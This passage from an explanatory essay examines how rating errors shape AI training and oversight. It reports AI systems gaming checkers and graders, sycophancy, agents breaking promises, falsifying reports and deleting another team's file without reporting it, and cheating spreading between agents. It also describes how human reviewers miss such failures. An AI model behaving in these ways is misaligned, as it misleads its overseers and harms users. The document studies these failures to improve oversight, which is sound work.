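| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped improving at 64.3% |
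| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell to 0.6% |

Gupta and Joshi give the two percentages, along with 85.6% for a model trained with the correct checker.

Wrongly rejecting a format did little lasting damage because the model could switch to another and still be rewarded for right answers. Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When opening with "Certainly" was enough to earn the reward, a model could still do the sum properly, but training no longer rewarded it for improving its arithmetic. When "python" earned the reward, the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

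The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the model learned to produce more of those wrong answers.

For a model to learn a trick, the trick also has to get more reward than an honest attempt. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model did not adopt a trigger word that worked only half the time. By the same logic, a trick that fools half of all raters should not get more reward on questions the model usually gets right, but it could on hard questions, where an honest attempt usually fails.

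Checkers with natural flaws can cause the same problem. One study in the survey used an LLM judge that tended to approve the opening words of a reasoned answer. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

### The best-scored of 100 answers

Training favors answers with high scores, and an answer can get a high score because it is good or because the score is wrong. Suppose

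score = quality + rater error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The error depends on the answer, so it might reflect how confident the answer sounds. The scores are right on average across all answers.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers is about 3.5 points above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of those points, or about 1.8.

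| Answers to choose from | Winner's score | Real quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The errors average zero over all answers but 1.8 points over the winners. Choosing by score still helps the developer, since the winner is 1.8 points better than a random answer (perfect scores would have found one 2.5 points better). But the scores make that advantage look twice as large as it is, and the overstatement grows with the number of answers.

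If the first rater made a one-off mistake, new ratings of the winner would average 1.8 and show that the first rating was too high. But if the answer has a feature that misleads everyone, new raters would also give it about 3.5, and the error would go unnoticed.

Rare but large errors can do more damage. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong but contain a trick that always gets the top score, and raters judge every other answer perfectly. A developer who picks an answer at random will pick a trick answer 1% of the time. That rises to 10% when picking the highest-rated of 10 answers, and 63% when picking the highest-rated of 100. In that last case, raters who are right about 99% of all answers are wrong about most of the answers picked.

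The equal split between quality and error is an assumption, but Gupta and Joshi describe one study that roughly measured such a split. Researchers trained a language model against a reward model that scored each step of its reasoning. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain came from the wording.

Unlike picking from a fixed set of answers, training also changes which answers the model writes. In another study they cite, the share of wrong answers that an automatic checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. A developer who had measured the checker's accuracy on a weaker model's answers would have greatly overestimated its value for a stronger one.

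### What happens when developers train on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on April 25, and the full rollback began three days later.

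The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

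Before the launch, standard tests showed no problems, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because the aggregate results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The users' ratings were probably an accurate measure of how much they liked the answers, but a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. If raters like flattery, they tend to rate the more flattering version higher, and a larger trial could have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. But the episode is weak evidence about thumbs ratings on their own, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data.

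#### Higher approval without more correct answers

Research in 2024 found that training on human approval can raise approval without making answers more correct. The opening example, in which raters pass 830 right answers and 70 wrong ones, shows how this might happen.

Suppose raters always flag the same kinds of answers, and training teaches the model to give only the kinds that pass. The true error rate falls from 10% to 7.8% (70 out of 900), but the reported error rate falls from 10% to zero. Before training, the raters were exactly right about the total number of errors. Afterward, they miss every remaining error, even though their judgment hasn't changed.

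In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about AI systems that do safety research. They offer no measurements, but argue that if developers train these systems on human approval, the remaining mistakes will mostly be of the kinds that reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument is most convincing for work that reviewers systematically misjudge, because on other work their feedback would also remove the serious errors.

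#### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model may also learn to work out what its grader wants and do that. When the grader rewards good work, this produces the same behavior as trying to do good work, so no one can tell from the answers which of the two the model learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of them on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they couldn't complete without a certain tool, and required them to promise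 a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward than it had earlier. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. On choices of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version also followed the grader's preference more than the early one did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training. This suggests the model had not simply become better at absorbing the documents.

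The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The study also used automated graders, so it doesn't show how strongly models learn to please human raters.

### Which rating errors are random?

Given enough data, rating errors don't harm a reward model if they are unrelated to the content of the answers. Even a consistent habit can meet this condition. If a rater always picks the first answer but the developer shuffles the order, the rater's votes are random with respect to content. If 20% of votes come from such raters, the effect is the same as reversing 10% of the labels at random.

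| Rating error | Related to the content? | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the wrong button | No | Smaller score gaps, which more data can offset |
| Being stricter than other raters | No, if one rater compares both answers | None |
| Favoring the answer shown first | No, if the order is shuffled | Same as random reversals |
| Having no settled preference | Partly | Some of the error remains |
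| Favoring answers that agree with the user | Yes | More agreement |
| Passing an answer because most of it is right | Yes | Little pressure to remove isolated errors |

Unsettled preferences are the hardest to classify because they can look like pure noise in one person's ratings and still shift the average across raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a dataset on harmful requests, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half, so averaging in their ratings would make harmful requests look milder. Part of this gap may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

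In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added 12 million unchecked comparisons to a reward model's training data, and the model did no better than before. When they used comparisons that people or language models had checked, the results improved steadily as they added more. If most errors in preference data were random, adding that many unchecked comparisons should have helped too.

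They also reversed the labels of some comparisons that their checks had rejected, and adding these improved the reward model further. The random-flip formula predicts this improvement when more than half of the labels are wrong. But the 12 million comparisons came from a pool without human labels, so the result is better evidence about automatic labeling than about human raters. The extra comparisons may also have been too similar to the original ones for the reward model to learn much from them.

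The optimistic case therefore holds for lapses and for habits whose effects a developer can remove by randomizing, while a preference for agreement and a tolerance for isolated errors fit the pessimistic case. Some content-related errors do no visible harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, weak software tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on other problems.

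It is uncertain how much of the error in human preference data is random and how much is shared by all raters, but shared errors make up a larger fraction of the error in a reward model's scores as the dataset grows. Suppose that with a small dataset, random errors account for 90% of the error variance in the scores and shared errors account for the other 10%. With 100 times as much data, the random part shrinks to a hundredth of its size and the shared part stays the same, so shared errors make up about 92% of the remaining error variance. The language model is then trained on scores that contain these shared errors.

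## Can human ratings decide whether one particular output should be trusted?

Rating errors can cancel out over a large set of training data, but not when someone has to release or block a single output. Even an accurate failure rate doesn't show whether a particular output is one of the failures. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of cheating in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

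If a company runs GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 times on similar tasks, it should expect cheating in about 80 runs. The company can use this estimate to choose a model or budget for repairs, but not to identify which runs to distrust.

The average may also be the wrong probability for a particular run. The 0.8% figure is a mean over 25 scenarios, so it could come from a model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Faisal reports a 4.1% rate for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

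Failures can also cluster. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed AI agents in networks of 256 agents, where they could see their neighbors' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A reviewer who finds one agent cheating therefore has good reason to check the agents around it, even if the average rate of cheating is low.

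### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose one output in 1,000 is dangerous, and reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous outputs and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. Reviewing a million outputs would produce these results.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

The reviewers miss 100 dangerous outputs, and only 900 of their 50,850 flags (1.8%) are real. In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of safe outputs they wrongly flag, then

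chance that a flag is real = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Catching more of the dangerous outputs would barely raise the share of flags that are real. Even if reviewers caught all 1,000, only 2% of flags would be real, because reviewers would also wrongly flag 5% of the 999,000 safe outputs. For half the flags to be real, reviewers would have to cut that false-alarm rate to about 0.09%.

The review still has some value. A flagged output is about 18 times as likely to be dangerous as a random one, and the chance that an output is dangerous falls from 1 in 1,000 before review to about 1 in 9,500 if it passes.

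The developer can also recover the true failure rate from these flags, even though nearly all of them are wrong. The raw flag rate of 5.085% is about 50 times too high, but a developer who knows *c* and *f* can correct it:

estimated failure rate = (flag rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Here the corrected estimate is (5.085% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 0.1%, which equals the true rate. But when failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the reviewers' false-alarm rate were 5.1% and the developer assumed 5%, the estimate would be about 0.22%, more than double the true rate.

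#### When failures are common

The same reviewers would be much more believable if failures were common. The table applies their catch and false-alarm rates to the cheating rates that Gray Swan measured for four models. The first row repeats the example.

| System under review | Share of runs that fail | Chance that a flag is real | Failures among passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |
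| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 13% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 61% | 1 in 110 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 95% | 1 in 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 97% | 1 in 7 |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a user could trust almost any flag but should worry about the runs that passed. With GPT-6.2 Astra, most flags would be false alarms, and a run that passed would very probably be fine, though it would probably have been fine without any review. A reviewer's verdict on a single run therefore means little unless we know the system's overall failure rate.

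#### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

It can make sense to block a flagged output even if the flag is probably wrong. The example has 55.5 false alarms for every real catch, so blocking flagged outputs is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 55.5 times as much as a false alarm. The table shows the total cost for a million outputs, excluding reviewers' pay, if each false alarm costs $10.

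| Cost of one miss | Release everything | Block flagged outputs | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100,000 | about $510,000 | about $10 million |
| $1,000 | $1 million | about $600,000 | about $10 million |
| $1 million | $1 billion | about $100 million | about $10 million |

If a miss costs $100, the developer should ignore the flags. At $1,000, following the flags is the cheapest policy. At $1 million, even outputs that reviewers passed are too risky to release, and the developer shouldn't use the system for this job unless its failure rate falls or the review improves. The developer should act on reviewers' verdicts only if a miss costs between about 55 and 9,500 times as much as a false alarm.

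### Why review gets worse when the system is usually right

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers stay equally alert whatever they see. But in the example, a reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day would, in a week, see about one dangerous output and raise about 50 false alarms, so nearly every output they flag would turn out to be safe.

A reviewer who learned to ignore those suspicions and approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, but would miss every dangerous output.

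A manager might not notice the decline. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 50% and nothing else changed, missed dangerous outputs would rise from 100 to 500, but total flags would fall by less than 1%. If tired reviewers also raised fewer false alarms, the drop in flags would look like an improvement in the AI system.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on several ways attention fails. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely ("approval fatigue"). People also accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong ("automation bias"), and seeing its answer before forming their own makes them more likely to agree with it ("anchoring"). Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests.

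Skill can decline along with attention. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, and so is less prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents.

One objection they consider is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the person has to keep in mind. The reply is plausible, but much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, and they don't measure how quickly people get worse at reviewing current agents.

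#### Two experiments on checking an AI model's answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge answers from a model they know to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The two-option questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could answer them from memory. The model's answers were right 75% of the time in both experiments.

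In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with the model and then revised their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by copying the model's original answers. On average, they moved toward the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Someone who began at 50% confidence and moved by the average amount would have ended up 82% confident in the model's answer when it was right and 69% confident when it was wrong.

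These figures also give a rough estimate of how often participants caught the model's errors. The model was wrong on 192 of the questions, one per person, and participants got 72 of those right, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected its answer on about 18% of the questions it had right. The 38% overstates how often they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the model had switched to the correct answer itself. In most of the others, people noticed a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several questions. Those methods would work less well on a model that was consistently wrong.

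Participants in the first experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read the model's written answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of things to check, written by the same model.

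Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group beat the model's 75%. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer, even if that part didn't settle the question.

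Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Seeing the same answers may have led the others to make the same mistakes. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

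Some of the added confidence in wrong answers may have come from misleading web pages rather than a bias toward the model. The participants also weren't experts, and the models are now old. But a quarter of the answers were wrong, so they had far more errors to practice on than people who check a system that fails once in 1,000 runs.

An earlier, more encouraging study found that people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people did well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn what only people now know.

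#### Confident wording

Reviewers who can't check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. Their participants were bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Participants saw a difficult geography question and only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

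On average, participants relied on about 65% of replies with confident openings. The researchers separately used a standard multiple-choice test to measure how often models were wrong when they sounded certain. They then multiplied the two rates to estimate the risk that someone would rely on a confident wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate model they tested.

| Language | People rely on confident wording | Confident answers that are wrong | Estimated risk |
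|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese. The extra hedging therefore didn't necessarily make the Japanese answers safer, and a developer who studied only English speakers would underestimate the risk.

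The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. Participants in this experiment couldn't judge the answers because they never saw them, but a real reviewer might notice that an answer is implausible. The two rates also come from different sets of questions. Relying on a confident reply can be reasonable, since 89% of GPT-4o's confident answers in English were right, but confident wording hardly helps a reviewer find the 11% that were wrong.

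### Can approved pieces add up to a wrong safety judgment?

Some decisions depend on many outputs. Bowkis and colleagues consider AI agents that research whether the next AI system is safe to use. They worry that people could approve each piece of research, perhaps correctly, and still combine the pieces into a far too optimistic assessment.

In one example, agents produce ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not "scheming" (pursuing a hidden goal). The papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but if they all rely on the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave, they could all be misleading.

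Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new system is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a test that an honest system would always pass and a scheming system would pass half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. After ten passes, the probability that the system is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. Each test can still have a 50% pass rate for scheming systems overall if it catches slightly more than half of them when the theory is right. But a scheming system would then pass all ten tests about 10% of the time, so after ten passes the probability of scheming is about 1 in 41. That is 100 times the probability we get by treating the tests as independent, even though the uncertainty stated in every paper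 is correct. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave the probability at about 1 in 41.

Reviewing the papers one at a time can't reveal this problem, because the error is in how they relate to each other. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of such links: the agents may share training data and internal weights, the human reviewers may share biases, and the research may share methods and assumptions. Some links are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others may appear only across a whole group of papers. An assessor could choose a few key papers to make the links easier to trace, but if an agent chooses them, the assessor has to trust its judgment about which papers matter.

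Correlation between errors can sometimes help. If a plan has 100 steps that must all be right, and each approved step has a 99% chance of being right, only 37% of such plans would be free of mistakes if errors were independent, but more would be if the errors clustered in a few plans. Correlation is dangerous when one piece of evidence is supposed to catch what another misses, as in the ten papers.

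Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also share assumptions. They expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, which can be near-copies of each other and produce much more research than people can compare. In most fields, later experiments expose a shared mistake, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. The logic is sound, but its practical importance depends on how strongly the errors are correlated and how much of that correlation the assessors overlook. Nobody has measured either for this kind of research.

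### What case-by-case review is still good for

The strongest argument for reviewing single outputs is that some failures are obvious. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 dangerous outputs are blatant, such as a command to delete a customer database. If reviewers flag only blatant failures, they might catch 99% of them and wrongly flag one safe output in 10,000. They would then flag 495 dangerous outputs and about 100 safe ones, so about 83% of their flags would be correct. But they would miss the 500 subtle failures, so their approval would mean only that they saw nothing obviously wrong.

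Reviewing an agent's actions while it works can also prevent damage that later analysis can't undo. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, because agents are designed to work out their own steps. A reviewer who stops one irreversible action has done something useful even if their overall accuracy is poor.

Accountability is another argument for human review. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and override their outputs. A named reviewer gives an injured person someone to question, and a record of each approval helps investigators reconstruct what happened. This argument holds even when reviewers miss some dangerous outputs, but the error rate limits what we can fairly expect of them. In the example, 100 dangerous outputs get through even though the reviewers catch 90%.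 A company that blames the reviewers for those misses hides its own decision to run a system that would predictably produce them.

Review may also deter people from misusing a system, even if it doesn't catch every attempt. Suppose a company checks a random 5% of requests and recognizes 90% of the harmful ones it checks. Each harmful request has a 4.5% chance of being caught, but someone who makes 50 of them has a 90% chance of being caught at least once. The calculation fails if the person finds a type of request that reviewers always miss.

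Deterrence is less dependable for AI agents. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Warnings that listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, so visible rejections may not deter other agents.

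Judging cases one at a time can also make aggregate figures more accurate. Kouremetis's team audited 1,518 runs one by one and found cheating in 37.1% of those that had passed, or about 15% of all runs in the condition without warnings. An earlier analysis by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. The models and test conditions differed, so closer auditing may explain only part of the gap.

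NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported, which guards against false alarms but not missed cases. The UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to find cheating, and estimated how many cases the monitor missed by testing it on ones that people had already identified. Both warn that their figures may leave out some cheating.

The labels' usefulness depends on which outputs the auditors choose. In the example with a million outputs, auditors who carefully checked 1,000 random flags would find about 18 dangerous outputs, enough to show that most flags are false. If they checked 1,000 random passed outputs instead, they would probably find none, because only about one in 9,500 is dangerous. They would need to check about 28,000 passed outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous output that the reviewers had missed, and they could still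 fail to recognize it.

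## What makes judgments of single cases more reliable?

Careful auditing finds errors that ordinary review misses, but few developers can afford it for every output. Cheaper methods extract more information from ordinary ratings or reserve careful checks for the cases that need them most. Some of these methods change the verdict on a case, while others only flag doubtful verdicts or correct the average without changing individual verdicts.

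### Giving the AI's doubtful cases to people

An AI rater and a human rater can correct each other only if they tend to make mistakes on different items. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority's label counted as correct.

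The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes and reasoned from them to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 30 runs gave "accurate" and 10 gave "inaccurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 75% confidence.

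The researchers also recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking, and used about 5.5 of their ratings per sentence. A single human rating was right 75.1% of the time, the majority rating 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), and the AI rater 87.7%.

People did better than the AI on the sentences where the AI was least confident. When its confidence was 62% or less, the researchers replaced its verdict with the human majority's. In a later round, people rated the doubtful sentences using evidence the AI had collected.

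| Who judged the doubtful sentences | 280 doubtful sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| Majority of people without help | 71.3% | about 92% | 89.3% |
| Majority of people with evidence | 84.5% | about 92% | 91.3% |

The AI judged the other 1,638 sentences in every row, and its accuracy on them can be calculated from the other two columns. It was fairly confident but wrong on about 125 of those sentences, and no person reviewed them. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

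The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement is probably somewhat inflated. But a range of cutoffs below 74% also did better than the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

#### Evidence or a verdict?

The researchers also tested which parts of the AI's work people should see. They divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The table shows the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups.

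| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score did not prevent this drop, and showing only the verdict and confidence score also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Quotes without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

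One explanation is that a quote can still be relevant when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. People have to work out what the quote implies unless they also see the AI's verdict, which they can simply accept. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people who read a model's full written answers likewise became more confident in wrong ones.

Warnings and bonuses did not stop the AI's errors from misleading raters. Raters saw a warning that the AI's information could be misleading, and some groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Even when offered this bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on the cases the AI got wrong than raters who had no help.

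Another group of raters saw two AI arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from that of raters without help. This was a weak test of debate because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display.

#### When raters improve

The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, the accuracy of single ratings without help was 82.7% across all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence score lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

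Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% result. Earlier participants could join that round, and their single ratings were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences. Practiced raters later reached 74.1% without any help. In the later round, sending doubtful sentences to people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. The benefit of combining people with the AI is therefore better established than the benefit of showing them evidence.

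### Do people and AI judges find the same cases hard?

Dividing the work between people and an AI helps most if they struggle with different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open-weight language models rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance.

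The researchers fitted a statistical model to the human ratings and another to the LLM ratings:

log-odds of the next higher score = summary's quality − rater's severity − severity of the criterion − threshold for that score

Cong and colleagues measured how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion by averaging the distance between the actual ratings and the ratings the model predicted. For example, a strict rater should give a good summary a lower score than a lenient rater would.

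People's and LLM judges' estimates of quality correlated moderately, at .37, but their estimates of which judgments were hard correlated at only .15. Between just the three human experts and the seven largest LLMs, the rank correlation was .69 for quality and .09 for difficulty.

Part of this contrast may come from noise, because each human quality estimate is based on 32 ratings, eight for each of the four criteria, while each difficulty estimate is based on only eight. Still, the groups differed systematically by criterion. The researchers counted a judgment as hard if its score was above the median for that group of raters.

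| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

If this pattern holds for stronger models, a developer could assign more of the consistency checks to people and more of the coherence ratings to LLMs. But "hard" here means that ratings were scattered or unexpected, not that they were wrong, so a summary that misled every judge on all four criteria could look easy.

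The results also show a gap in a common test of whether an LLM judge can replace human raters. A developer holds out each person's ratings in turn and checks whether the LLM agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does. An LLM can pass this test on average and still do badly on a particular kind of case that people find easy. Cong and colleagues tried to predict such cases from features like length and the number of digits, but the AUC was only 0.63, which is too low for a developer to rely on the prediction alone.

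### Weighting raters by their accuracy

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. The Dawid–Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how accurate each rater is without needing the correct answers in advance. For answers that are either right or wrong, it works like this:

1. Take the majority's verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
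2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers to estimate how often they flag wrong answers and how often they flag right ones. Also estimate the base rate of wrong answers.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each item is wrong, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the provisional answers, until the estimates stop changing.

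The calculation in step 3 is

odds that an answer is wrong = base odds × product over raters of (chance of this verdict if wrong / chance of this verdict if right)

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong. Rater A flags 90% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, while raters B and C each flag 50% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. If A flags an answer and the others pass it, the odds that it is wrong are (0.1/0.9) × (0.9/0.02) × (0.5/0.7) × (0.5/0.7), or about 2.6 to 1.

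| A | B | C | Majority's verdict | Estimated chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Passes | Passes | Right | 72% |
| Passes | Flags | Flags | Wrong | 3% |

The method overrules the majority in both cases. It also distinguishes between kinds of mistake, so a flag from someone who rarely flags anything counts for more than one from someone who flags a third of all answers. But each rater has to judge enough items for the method to estimate their error rates well.

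The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently once we know whether an answer is right or wrong. If most raters share an error, the provisional answer will be wrong, and the method will lower its accuracy estimates for the few raters who got it right. In the earlier jury example, each rater was right on 70% of ordinary cases and 30% of misleading ones, for an overall accuracy of 62%. With a very large crowd, the method would treat the majority's verdict as correct in every case and estimate that each rater was right 70% of the time. It would also assign almost 100% probability to every verdict, including the fifth that are wrong.

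This limit helps explain why Dawid–Skene did little to improve the verdicts of Kohli's nine LLM judges. A developer can reduce the problem by mixing in items with known answers, so that step 2 compares raters with those answers and not only with the majority's opinion. But this will reveal a shared error only if some of the known items tend to cause the same error.

### When a minority knows the answer

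As the jury example showed, votes alone don't reveal which majorities are wrong. Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, raters give their own answer and also predict how many others will agree with them. The rule picks the answer that is more common than they predicted.

*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule by asking whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Reno is to the west, but most people say east because most of Nevada is east of most of California. Suppose the answers and predictions are as follows.

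| Answer | Share who give it | How many people they expect to agree | Implied share for "west" |
|---|---|---|---|
| West (correct) | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| East | 70% | 90% | 10% |

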